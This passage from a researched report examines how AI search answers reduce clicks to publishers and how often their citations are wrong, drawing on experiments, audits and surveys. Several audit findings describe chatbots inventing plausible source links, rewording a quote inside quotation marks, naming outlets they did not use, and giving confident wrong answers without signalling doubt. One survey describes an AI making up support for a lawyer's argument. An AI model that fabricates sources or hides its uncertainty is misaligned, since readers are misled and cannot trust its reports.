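| Clicks on ordinary, unpaid results, per search | 0.62 | 0.37 | −39.8% |
| Share of searches with no visit to an outside site | 54% | 73% | +34.5% |

(The researchers calculated the changes from unrounded figures.) A hundred such searches led to about 25 fewer visits to outside websites. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension only hid Overviews. People in the control group didn't make up for the lost visits by searching more.

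Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87 percent of them. When an Overview was lower on the page, hiding it made no measurable difference. But Google decides the position and may put Overviews lower for different kinds of questions, so this comparison between positions isn't causal.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The groups gave almost the same ratings on all three, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything more than a small difference. Over 95 percent of people either noticed no change in their searches or weren't sure whether there had been one.

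Overviews may help readers in ways the survey missed. In the podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told the host, Eric Seufert, that an Overview might make each search slightly more convenient without anybody remembering it two weeks later. The survey did detect a larger change among people whom the extension sent to AI Mode, who rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. The real decline may have been larger, since those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to drop out. None of these measures shows whether people with Overviews ended up with more correct answers or fewer.

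Two weeks is a short time to form new habits. After the main experiment, the researchers swapped the groups of participants who kept the extension, and Sen told Seufert the results were consistent. Sen thinks the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past Overviews, or grow if search comes to resemble AI Mode. Participants in the AI Mode group who stayed with it visited outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, but the dropouts make that comparison unreliable.

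### Google's reply

Google maintains that the visits it still sends are more valuable. In 2025, Liz Reid, who runs its search product, described clicks from pages with AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks" that show more intent to buy and lead to longer visits. Nick Fox, another Google executive, questioned the methods behind reports of falling traffic and said that "the web is thriving." Google also disputed the Pew Research Center's finding that people clicked about half as often when an AI summary appeared.

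If Overviews mainly removed visits in which people glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits should show more engagement on average. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often visitors pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. This counts against Google's claim about engagement, though time on a page is known to be a noisy measure. The study didn't measure purchases or publishers' revenue, so Reid's point about intent to buy remains open.

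Google seems to lose little. It pays for the computing that produces the summaries and takes on some legal risk, but it keeps the searcher and the prominent spot at the top of the page. Clicks on advertisements held steady whether or not the Overview appeared.

### From single searches to a publisher's traffic

By rough arithmetic, publishers lost about 16 percent of their visits from Google, less than the 39.8 percent fall because most searches didn't trigger an Overview. Of every hundred searches, 41 triggered one, and each Overview reduced clicks to outside sites by about a quarter of a click on average, which makes about 10 lost clicks. The control group clicked through to outside sites about 53 times per hundred searches, so without Overviews the figure would have been around 63. The loss would be higher for a site that answers factual questions and close to nothing for a site that people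 look up by name.

News reports often cite more dramatic figures. The UCLA Anderson Review, citing the research firm SparkToro, reports that up to 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. It also reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff.

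AI can't account for all of this. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than half of the searches that triggered an Overview ended without a visit to an outside site, even when the extension had hidden the Overview. Google had already been answering simple questions on its own pages for years. Business Insider's figures start seven months before ChatGPT was released, and a news site can also lose search traffic because Google changes its rankings or because news is slow.

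People can also skip the search engine. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed web users who took up AI tools in 2022 and 2023, and found that their use of traditional search engines eventually fell by more than 20 percent. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots replace web browsing or rearrange it. Search Engine Journal reports that the study's 4,394 desktop users visited a larger number of different websites each week after they took up a chatbot, and that their searches rose at first and then declined.

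Both results can be true, since people may search less and still visit more sites. Neither study assigned people to use AI, and people may well take up a chatbot because a new job or course gives them more to look up. The data on new users also come from an early period, when chatbots offered fewer links and Google's AI Overviews were not yet common. These data are a reason for caution about forecasts that people will stop visiting websites, but they are weak evidence of how Overviews affect a given search, which the randomized experiment measures much better.

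### Pages taken and readers sent

AI companies use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to gather training text and to find material for particular answers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, compares how many pages each company's crawlers request with how many visitors that company's products send back. For July 2025, it put this crawl-to-refer ratio at about 38,000 to one for Anthropic, 1,100 to one for OpenAI and 5 to one for Google.

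Most of the crawling behind the Anthropic figure had nothing to do with answering users, so it doesn't mean that 38,000 answers produced one visit. A crawler that collects training text may fetch a whole website in a day, with no reader who could click a link. Cloudflare estimated that training accounted for nearly 80 percent of AI crawling at the time. A company preparing a new model will therefore have a very high ratio of crawls to visits, however many links its chatbot provides. Google's ratio looks better partly because the same crawler also supplies its ordinary search results, which still send many visitors.

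The ratio's count of visits from chatbots is unreliable too. Websites identify where a visitor came from using data called the referrer, which the browser usually sends. Chatbot apps on phones and computers often omit it, so those visits aren't counted as coming from a chatbot. If only one in ten visits from chatbots carried the data, a true ratio of 3,800 would appear as 38,000.

The ratios also change quickly. Anthropic's was about 287,000 in January 2025, more than seven times the July figure, and its chatbot Claude gained web search in between. The July figures are now more than a year old. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells website owners tools to block crawlers or charge them. Its data are good evidence that AI companies fetch far more pages than they send readers, but not of how much income a particular site has lost.

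Crawling also costs websites money, because they pay for the computing and bandwidth to serve each page. Human visitors cost money too, but they may look at advertisements.

### Volunteers and their readers

Wikipedia's editors and the programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow don't earn anything from clicks, but they depend on visitors because new contributors start out as readers.

The evidence from Stack Overflow is clearer. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. These were Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, whose questions it then answered poorly. The people who stopped posting may have been content, because a chatbot answers faster and doesn't reject questions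 as duplicates. But other programmers with the same problem can't find an answer given in a private chat, or correct it or vote it down if it is wrong, as they could on Stack Overflow.

The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent compared with the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to AI answers and to people looking for information on social media, but couldn't say how much each contributed. The Foundation worries that fewer readers will mean fewer editors and donors. That is plausible, but the fall in page views doesn't show that the number of editors or donors has dropped. Most readers never edit, and the few who do may be the least likely to settle for an AI summary.

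If it happens, it will affect even people who never use a chatbot. A reader who notices a wrong date in a Wikipedia article can fix it for everyone, but pointing out the same mistake in a generated answer will at best get them a better reply in that conversation.

### One click that pays and checks

When a reader clicks on a source, the publisher gets a visitor it can earn money from, and the reader gets a chance to check the information. Search combined the two almost by accident. Someone who opened a health page to learn about grapefruit saw the publisher's name and perhaps a date, and could read the sentences around the one they needed. They might not have thought of this as checking, but it helped them judge what they read.

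Once readers get the answer first, they no longer need the page to find out about grapefruit. They may still click to learn more, buy something or check the answer. In deciding whether to check, they weigh the effort against the risk of a wrong answer, but not the publisher's need for visitors. Even readers who judge their own interests perfectly will therefore check less often than would be best for everyone.

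Sources get even fewer visits as chatbots become more accurate. If the office worker had checked answers by opening the linked pages, those pages would have lost all of that worker's visits once the chatbot improved. If a chatbot never made a mistake, nobody would have a reason to click through to verify its answers, and its sources would need some other income.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment directly supports the first part of this argument, since the visits did disappear. It shows that readers lost opportunities to check, but it doesn't measure how many of the 25 lost visits per hundred searches would have led a reader to notice an error. Most probably wouldn't have, because most people only wanted an answer, and the Overview often gave them a correct one. In Kaiser and colleagues' theme park task, people who did open websites still chose badly.

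Over time, the two losses can make each other worse. If a site loses its advertising income and closes or adds a paywall, later readers have one fewer place to confirm an answer, so checking takes more effort and catches fewer errors. The AI company also loses, because its system has less material to draw on. Nobody has measured this whole cycle, and publishers with subscribers or a wealthy owner may avoid it.

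### Opt-outs, licences and tolls

Most proposed remedies try to give publishers either control over their content or money for it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that publishers be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews. *Study*, Stronach's article for the trade publication MediaCat UK, reports that Google will test such controls in the UK before offering them worldwide. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, objected that the rules give publishers no way to earn money and leave enforcement against Google unclear.

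A more basic problem with opting out is that the Overview still appears at the top of the page, built from other people's content, and still keeps readers from clicking, as Agarwal and Sen point out in an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. A publisher that withdraws alone gives up its link in the summary and gets few visitors back. If most good publishers withdrew together, the summaries would get worse, but each publisher would then be tempted to return. Publishers also fear that leaving the Overviews could eventually hurt their ranking in the ordinary results.

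Licences pay publishers directly. Sen told Seufert that about 20 major international outlets had signed deals with Google. A licence can replace lost advertising income, but Agarwal and Sen note that it doesn't bring the readers who might have become subscribers, and it leaves the publisher dependent on a single customer. Small publishers are worse off, because Google can do without any one of them. A site about repairing old sewing machines, for example, may have the best page on the subject and still be too small for Google to negotiate with.

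Payment per crawl could reach such sites, since it needs no negotiation. Cloudflare began testing a version in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the website responds with a price, and the crawler either pays or doesn't get the page. But a price per crawl has little to do with how many people benefit, and the site's owner has to set it without knowing how the page will be used. An AI company may fetch a page once and use it in a million answers, or fetch it a hundred times and never use it.

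Payment per citation follows use more closely, because the publisher earns money each time its link appears. It would reward publishers even for answers that readers never click on, which is most of them. Links inside Overviews attracted only about 8 percent of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. They see payment per citation as an intermediate step, for the same reason that they doubt licences. It could also pay publishers for linked pages that played no part in producing the answer.

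These payments could keep sources in business without bringing readers back to them, so they would address the sources' half of the loss but not the readers'. Changes to the page might help with both. Google could make links more prominent, place the Overview lower down, or keep it folded until a user asks for it. Agarwal told Seufert that Google had announced more visible links, with unknown effects so far, but doubted that it would give up the top of the page without regulation. The experiment gives some reason to think that position matters, though only a trial that moved Overviews at random could settle it. Folding the summary would also inconvenience readers who only want a simple fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

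Courts and regulators have not yet decided how much of this Google owes anyone. Penske Media, an American publisher, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that Google forces publishers to supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into similar practices in December 2025. In American copyright law, it can matter whether a new use replaces the original in its market, so evidence that summaries replace visits may be relevant. Agarwal and Sen note that their experiment does not establish infringement or an antitrust violation.

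The table sets out how costs and benefits fall on each party, leaving aside whatever the remedies may change.

| Party | Under search | Under generation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Spends time finding and comparing pages, and sees where the information comes from | Often saves time on well-defined questions, but has to make a separate effort to check |
| Publisher | Supplies the page and usually gets a visit when somebody uses it | Supplies the page, bears the cost of crawling and gets fewer visits |
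| Volunteer contributor | Gets readers, some of whom become contributors | May lose readers and successors, with good evidence for Stack Overflow and less for Wikipedia |
| Platform | Sends people away and earns from advertisements beside the links | Pays for computing and some licences, and keeps people on its own pages |
| Third parties | Can reuse public questions and corrections, and receive advice from someone who has read the sources | Depend on a user who may not have checked, and find fewer public answers to reuse |

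## How often AI answers and their citations are wrong

Whether an answer is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers estimate this with audits, in which they ask publicly available AI systems a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. Published error rates range from about 4 percent to 94 percent. The systems differ, but much of that range comes from what each team counted as an error.

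### Ways a citation can fail

A reader checking a cited answer can look for six problems.

| Problem | How it shows | What it takes to find |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The link leads to an error page and a search for the title finds nothing | A click and a quick search |
| The source exists, but the details are wrong | The headline, date, publisher or quoted words differ from the original | Finding the original and comparing |
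| The source is real but doesn't support the claim | The page never mentions the claim, or contradicts it | Searching the whole page |
| The source supports only part of the claim | The page lacks one detail, or sounds less certain | Comparing the wording closely |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | The page agrees with the answer, so nothing looks wrong | Lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it |
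| The answer omits something that changes the conclusion | The answer gives no sign of it | Reading the source in full, and often other sources too |

A dead link is easy to notice, but it doesn't prove that the model invented the source, because publishers move and delete pages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced believable links to pages that had never existed. Some appeared to lead to the broadcasters' own news sites. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, pointed out that such a link on a polarizing topic can make it look as if NRK had removed an article without explanation.

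Wrong details can be harmless to a reader or quite serious. If a chatbot links to a copy of an article on Yahoo News, the reader still gets the right text, and only the original publisher loses out. But when the BBC asked Perplexity about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, it put reworded text in quotation marks and attributed it to the union's leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

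A page can contain the exact number in a claim without supporting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports a human review of numbers in papers that AI research agents had written from their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Someone who searched the experiment files for such a number would find it and might check no further. The proportion may be different for chatbot answers, which draw on web pages, but a checker should still read what the number measures.

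It is harder to spot when a source only partly supports an answer. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Most readers would accept that as a fair paraphrase, though the Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference very relevant.

Reading the linked page doesn't help much when the page itself is outdated or satirical. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity drew partly on a satirical column to explain hostility to Tesla, without mentioning that the column was satire.

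Some of the pages that AI answers cite were also written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI detector. The detector flagged about 16 percent of 19,154 pages, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the sources were bad.

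Omissions are the hardest errors to find because an answer can leave out important facts even when every sentence is correctly cited. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, it relied on the Kremlin and a Russian embassy, which don't mention the two constitutional changes that extended his time in office. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes recording whether an answer preserves the important relationships in its source, but can't yet estimate how often answers lose them. The nearest figure comes from the BBC/EBU study, in which journalists found significant problems with context in 14 percent of answers.

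### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores measure some of these problems. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to.

Suppose the patient on simvastatin gets an answer with four sentences and two sources. Page A, from a health service, says grapefruit raises blood levels of simvastatin and advises patients to avoid the juice. Page B, a hospital leaflet, also says grapefruit raises these levels. It adds that grapefruit hardly affects pravastatin and that too much simvastatin can damage muscles.

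| Statement in the answer | Cited | Do the citations support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. | A, B | Yes, both do |
| It hardly affects pravastatin. | A | No, only B says so |
| People on simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice and Seville oranges. | A | Partly, since A doesn't mention oranges |
| Too much simvastatin can damage muscles. | None | No |

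Only the first of the four statements has full support, so citation recall is 25 percent. The two citations on that statement support it, and the answer contains four citations in total, so precision is 50 percent. A grader who accepts partial support would put precision at 75 percent.

All four statements are true, however. A low recall score means that readers can't confirm the answer from the links beside each sentence, and some of the failures are only misplaced links. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in AI research reports, labels these separately. The scores can also be too high. If the system deleted the two weaker links, precision would rise to 100 percent, although readers would be no better off. An answer that copied one false sentence from an unreliable website and linked to it would score 100 percent on both precision and recall.

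Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang applied these measures to generative search in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), for which people graded answers from four search engines by hand. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that citations in those answers fully supported only 51.5 percent of the statements. About three quarters of the citations supported the statement beside them.

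*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) repeats roughly these figures but describes the systems as biomedical, although Liu, Zhang and Liang tested general search engines. So people misreport sources too, but none of the audits described here graded human writers on the same scale.

### Tests on the news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether chatbots could trace a passage to its source. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when searched on Google, returned the source article within the first three results.

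The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong 37 percent of the time and Grok 3 94 percent. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies, and it never declined to answer.

This test is poor evidence about ordinary questions, because few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, so the best reply would sometimes have been "I don't know". The test therefore measured how readily the tools declined to answer as well as how well they searched. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok were right more often than the free ones but also wrong more often, mainly because they gave definite answers when they could have declined. The lack of doubt in the tools' answers is probably the more useful finding, since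 it means users can't rely on a chatbot to warn them when it may be wrong.

The BBC/EBU study used questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 of these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and 20 percent of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Several answers named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, including one from Copilot that also gave the date he died.

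Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. By rough arithmetic, the rate without Gemini would have been 18 percent. The test may have made Gemini look worse than it is in normal use, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or to nothing, and the study suggests that the request may have been a cause. Even if it was, naming a source that the chatbot hasn't used is misleading.

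Accuracy problems varied much less, from 18 to 22 percent across the four assistants. The graders worked for news organizations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over their content, which could have made them strict. They were also well placed to notice when an answer misrepresented their own reporting.

### Medical answers and AI Overviews

Hand grading is slow, so larger audits use another language model as the grader. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such grader, SourceCheckup, and applies it to 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30 percent of its statements. In an early version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the automated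 grader agreed with doctors 88 percent of the time. That agreement is high enough to show a serious problem, but too low to distinguish a 30 percent rate from a 25 percent rate.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran a similar check in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. A model split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the pages the Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims and did not mention 7.0 percent. At least one cited page contradicted another 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4 percent.

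Only 11 percent of claims lacked support, but 58 percent of Overviews contained at least one such claim. A typical Overview contains 13 claims, so if each claim's chance of lacking support were independent of the others, about 78 percent of Overviews would have contained one. Unsupported claims therefore cluster in some Overviews, and a reader who finds one has reason to check the rest of that Overview more carefully.

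The 11 percent could be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect posts and videos from social media, so a claim that came from a cited YouTube video could count as unsupported. If all such claims were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because the forecast on a cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

The rate could also be too low. People checked 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 were "clear" verdicts, the label that 85 percent of all claims received. If 3 percent of the "clear" claims were really unsupported, a sample of 20 could easily include none of them, and the overall rate would be two or three percentage points higher.

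Cited sources supported 94.8 percent of claims about health, a higher share than for most topics. Across topics, the credibility of the sources was only weakly related to whether they supported the claims, so a link to a respected site is weak evidence that the site supports the sentence citing it.

### Why the figures disagree

Wu and colleagues found that sources failed to support about 30 percent of GPT-4o's medical statements. Xu and colleagues found that figure to be about 5 percent for health claims in Google's AI Overviews. Google's system may well be better, but the two teams also applied different rules. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it. Their method would divide the invented answer about grapefruit into five claims, because the advice about juice and oranges counts as two, and only the claim about Seville oranges would be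 unsupported. The same four sentences would therefore score 80 percent instead of 25 percent.

Graders disagree even when they follow the same rule. For their audit of Gemini's video citations, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had three models judge whether each video's transcript, title or description supported the claim. Across 11,943 claims on medicine, economics and general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rated 3.7 to 6.5 percent unsupported, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.2 rated 12.2 to 18.7 percent unsupported. The audit's headline range, from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 5, depends on both the grader and the subject.

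GPT-5.2 rejected claims mostly because they overstated their sources. For example, a video might say that a supplement may help some people sleep, while the answer says that it improves sleep. One careful person might accept that summary and another might reject it. In one sample, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, but its judgments closely matched a second annotator's on a different sample. The low and high rates are therefore both defensible, and users need to know which standard the auditors used before deciding how much to rely on such an answer.

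All three graders worked from text, which made the system look somewhat worse than it was. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for about a thousand of the claims, roughly a quarter of the rejected claims turned out to have support, sometimes from something shown on screen.

Error rates also depend on the questions asked. Journalists in the BBC/EBU study found significant problems other than sourcing in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Harder tasks push error rates up further. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict the exact rating, out of six, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. They did poorly even with web search.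 But picking the rating next to the right one is a much smaller mistake than calling a false claim true.

Results also depend on whether the system searches. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to four recent models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83 percent. The researchers then took the prompts for which each model had searched, reran them with search off, and had another model score the answers for accuracy out of five. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's average fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. The scoring was rough, since human scores were within one point of the scoring model's only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so Claude's small gain may not mean much. GPT-5.3-chat's drop is large enough to matter to an auditor deciding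 whether to leave search on.

The same product may search the web on one occasion and not on another. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told a *Wired* reporter that it hadn't happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR attributes the difference to the system's inconsistent decisions about when to search, though more news coverage may also have made the later question easier. An auditor who asked only once could have recorded either a wrong answer or a right one.

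### The trend since 2023

AI answers have probably become more reliable. Sources failed to support about half of statements in 2023, 30 percent in the test of GPT-4o, and 11 percent in AI Overviews in 2026. But those audits used different questions and rules, and the most recent used a particularly generous rule, so the figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear.

The BBC has come closest to repeating a test of AI answers. Its journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of answers from December 2024 and 37 percent of answers from May and June 2025. The number of answers without any direct link fell from 25 to one. The earlier test included paid products and the later one used only free versions, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement. But the chatbots also rarely declined to answer any more, and an assistant that stops declining can give both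 more right answers and more wrong ones. According to the BBC/EBU study, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31 percent of its news questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

Amani and colleagues tested models released between February and May 2026, making theirs the most current of these audits. They found that search results supported most claims in the answers, but some claims relied on pages the answer didn't cite. Claims that no search result supported were often inaccurate. Nobody had run the same test on earlier models, so the audit shows how reliable these models were but not whether reliability was improving. Companies have since released newer models, which may have lower error rates. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat its study on a rolling basis, which would measure progress better than comparing unrelated audits.

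### From error rates to misled readers

Researchers who audit AI answers count errors in the answers they request, which may be quite unlike the answers most people read. Half of the 55,393 searches in the AI Overviews audit were about sports, because sports dominated Google's list of trending searches, and only 278 were about health. The overall 11 percent may not apply to someone who mostly asks about medicines.

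Citation audits also miss most of what people do with chatbots. Amani and colleagues collected conversations donated by 613 users and found that ChatGPT searched the web in only about 6 percent of its replies, although the share was rising. Many of the other replies, such as help with an email, needed no source. Those that did contain facts usually had no search results to check them against, so an audit of links can't measure how often those facts were wrong.

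An audit also does not measure how many errors people believe. An unsupported claim may be true, and a reader may skip a false one or already know it is wrong. Xu and colleagues recorded the text of the Overviews and the pages they cited, but not whether anyone believed the mistakes or looked for a correction.

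## What people say about checking, and what their clicks show

Most people who use generative AI say they check its answers at least some of the time, but browsing records show that they rarely open the sources those answers cite. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say that they check, and people can check an answer without clicking its links. However, some of the survey figures are too high to explain this way.

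### What people report

In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 US adults about mistakes in generative AI. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that 70 percent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. When the researchers asked whether, why and how people checked the results, they got 890 usable replies. In 75 percent of these, people reported checking at least sometimes, and in 13 percent they said they always did.

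Only 25 percent mentioned comparing the answer with another source, such as a website or a search engine. People replied in their own words, so others may have done this without mentioning it. But for some, checking meant looking over the grammar and tone, which doesn't show whether a claim is true.

Some people who didn't check AI's answers said they used it only for entertainment or for tasks that hardly mattered. Others saw checking as "an extra step" that defeated the purpose of a tool they used to save time. Both are good reasons under the rule for when a check is worth the effort. Still others trusted AI because it had worked well for them, or because they believed it had access to the entire internet. The last reason is poor, because the internet contains plenty of errors and a model can misreport what it finds there.

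Other surveys give very different figures. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 percent of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people, or between 1 and 2 percent, said they always did. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that 84.6 percent of users cross-checked AI output against outside sources. In contrast, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees trusted AI output without checking it.

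Question wording probably explains part of this range. Someone who checks half the AI answers they get could truthfully say yes to both "Do you check AI answers?" and "Do you use AI answers without checking them?"

### Less gathering, more verifying?

The claim that AI moves effort from gathering information to verifying it comes mainly from Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether various kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI.

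In their written comments, 111 participants said that AI made it easier to find information, while 56 described extra work verifying answers that could be wrong. One of the 56, a lawyer, found that the AI made up information that supported whatever point the lawyer wanted to make.

The effort ratings support a weaker version of the claim. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, participants reported less effort with AI in 55 percent of the rated examples and more effort in only about 16 percent. They reported less effort more often, in 72 percent, for recalling and retrieving knowledge. The ratings can't show whether evaluation became easier or people did less of it. Lee and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes confused using less effort overall with using less effort to think critically.

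Participants reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the examples. Those more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report it; each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Participants with more confidence in their own ability reported somewhat more of it.

The survey behind this finding didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so its data can't separate justified confidence from overreliance. People may be most confident in AI on the tasks it does best, where checking is least worthwhile. The finding therefore doesn't establish that AI makes people careless, although it is often taken as a sign of that.

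Some participants had reasons for not checking that had little to do with confidence. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Eleven said checking wasn't their responsibility, including one who wrote marketing copy that another part of the team verified. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

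### What people say about clicking

Surveys about clicking on sources are easier to compare with browsing records. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries about AI answers in search results. Among those who had seen one in the past week, 33 percent said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never. Nearly 40 percent of those aged 18 to 24 reported clicking regularly, compared with 28 percent of those 55 and over.

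The research company Ipsos asked a representative sample of people in the UK a similar question for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 percent for AI Mode. About a fifth of people aged 25 to 35 said they would definitely need to click on a news or media link, compared with 15 percent of those aged 18 to 24 and 8 percent of those aged 55 and over. Both surveys suggest that older people click less, but they differ on whether the youngest adults click most.

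Employees say much the same about AI tools at work. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of an AI tool for human resources, 52 percent of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in its answers.

People sometimes click through to sources for reasons other than checking the answer. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 46 percent of people who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked through, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check, those who distrusted the answers should click more. Perhaps people who trust an answer click to learn more about the subject, or perhaps they came to trust AI answers because the sources they opened matched the answers. People who distrust an answer may also skip it and go straight to the ordinary search results.

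A year later, the institute asked people who used chatbots for news why they clicked through. Of those who clicked, 51 percent wanted further detail, 44 percent wanted to verify the news, and 43 percent wanted to check the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app track them in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 percent of which produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked a link inside it on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary result on 8 percent. They clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared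 with 16 percent for pages without one.

Google produces summaries more often for long queries and questions, but the difference in clicks remained when Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for query length, query form and each person's habits in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen is still better evidence that summaries reduce clicks.

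Pew's method probably missed some clicks. The researchers didn't see the pages people had seen, so they ran the same searches again in April and matched the links to the next address each person had visited. If a result had dropped off the page by then, a click on it would have counted as leaving for another site. They also collected at most three links per summary. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 1 percent, but probably not many times higher, since a desktop page showed only three sources unless the reader asked for more.

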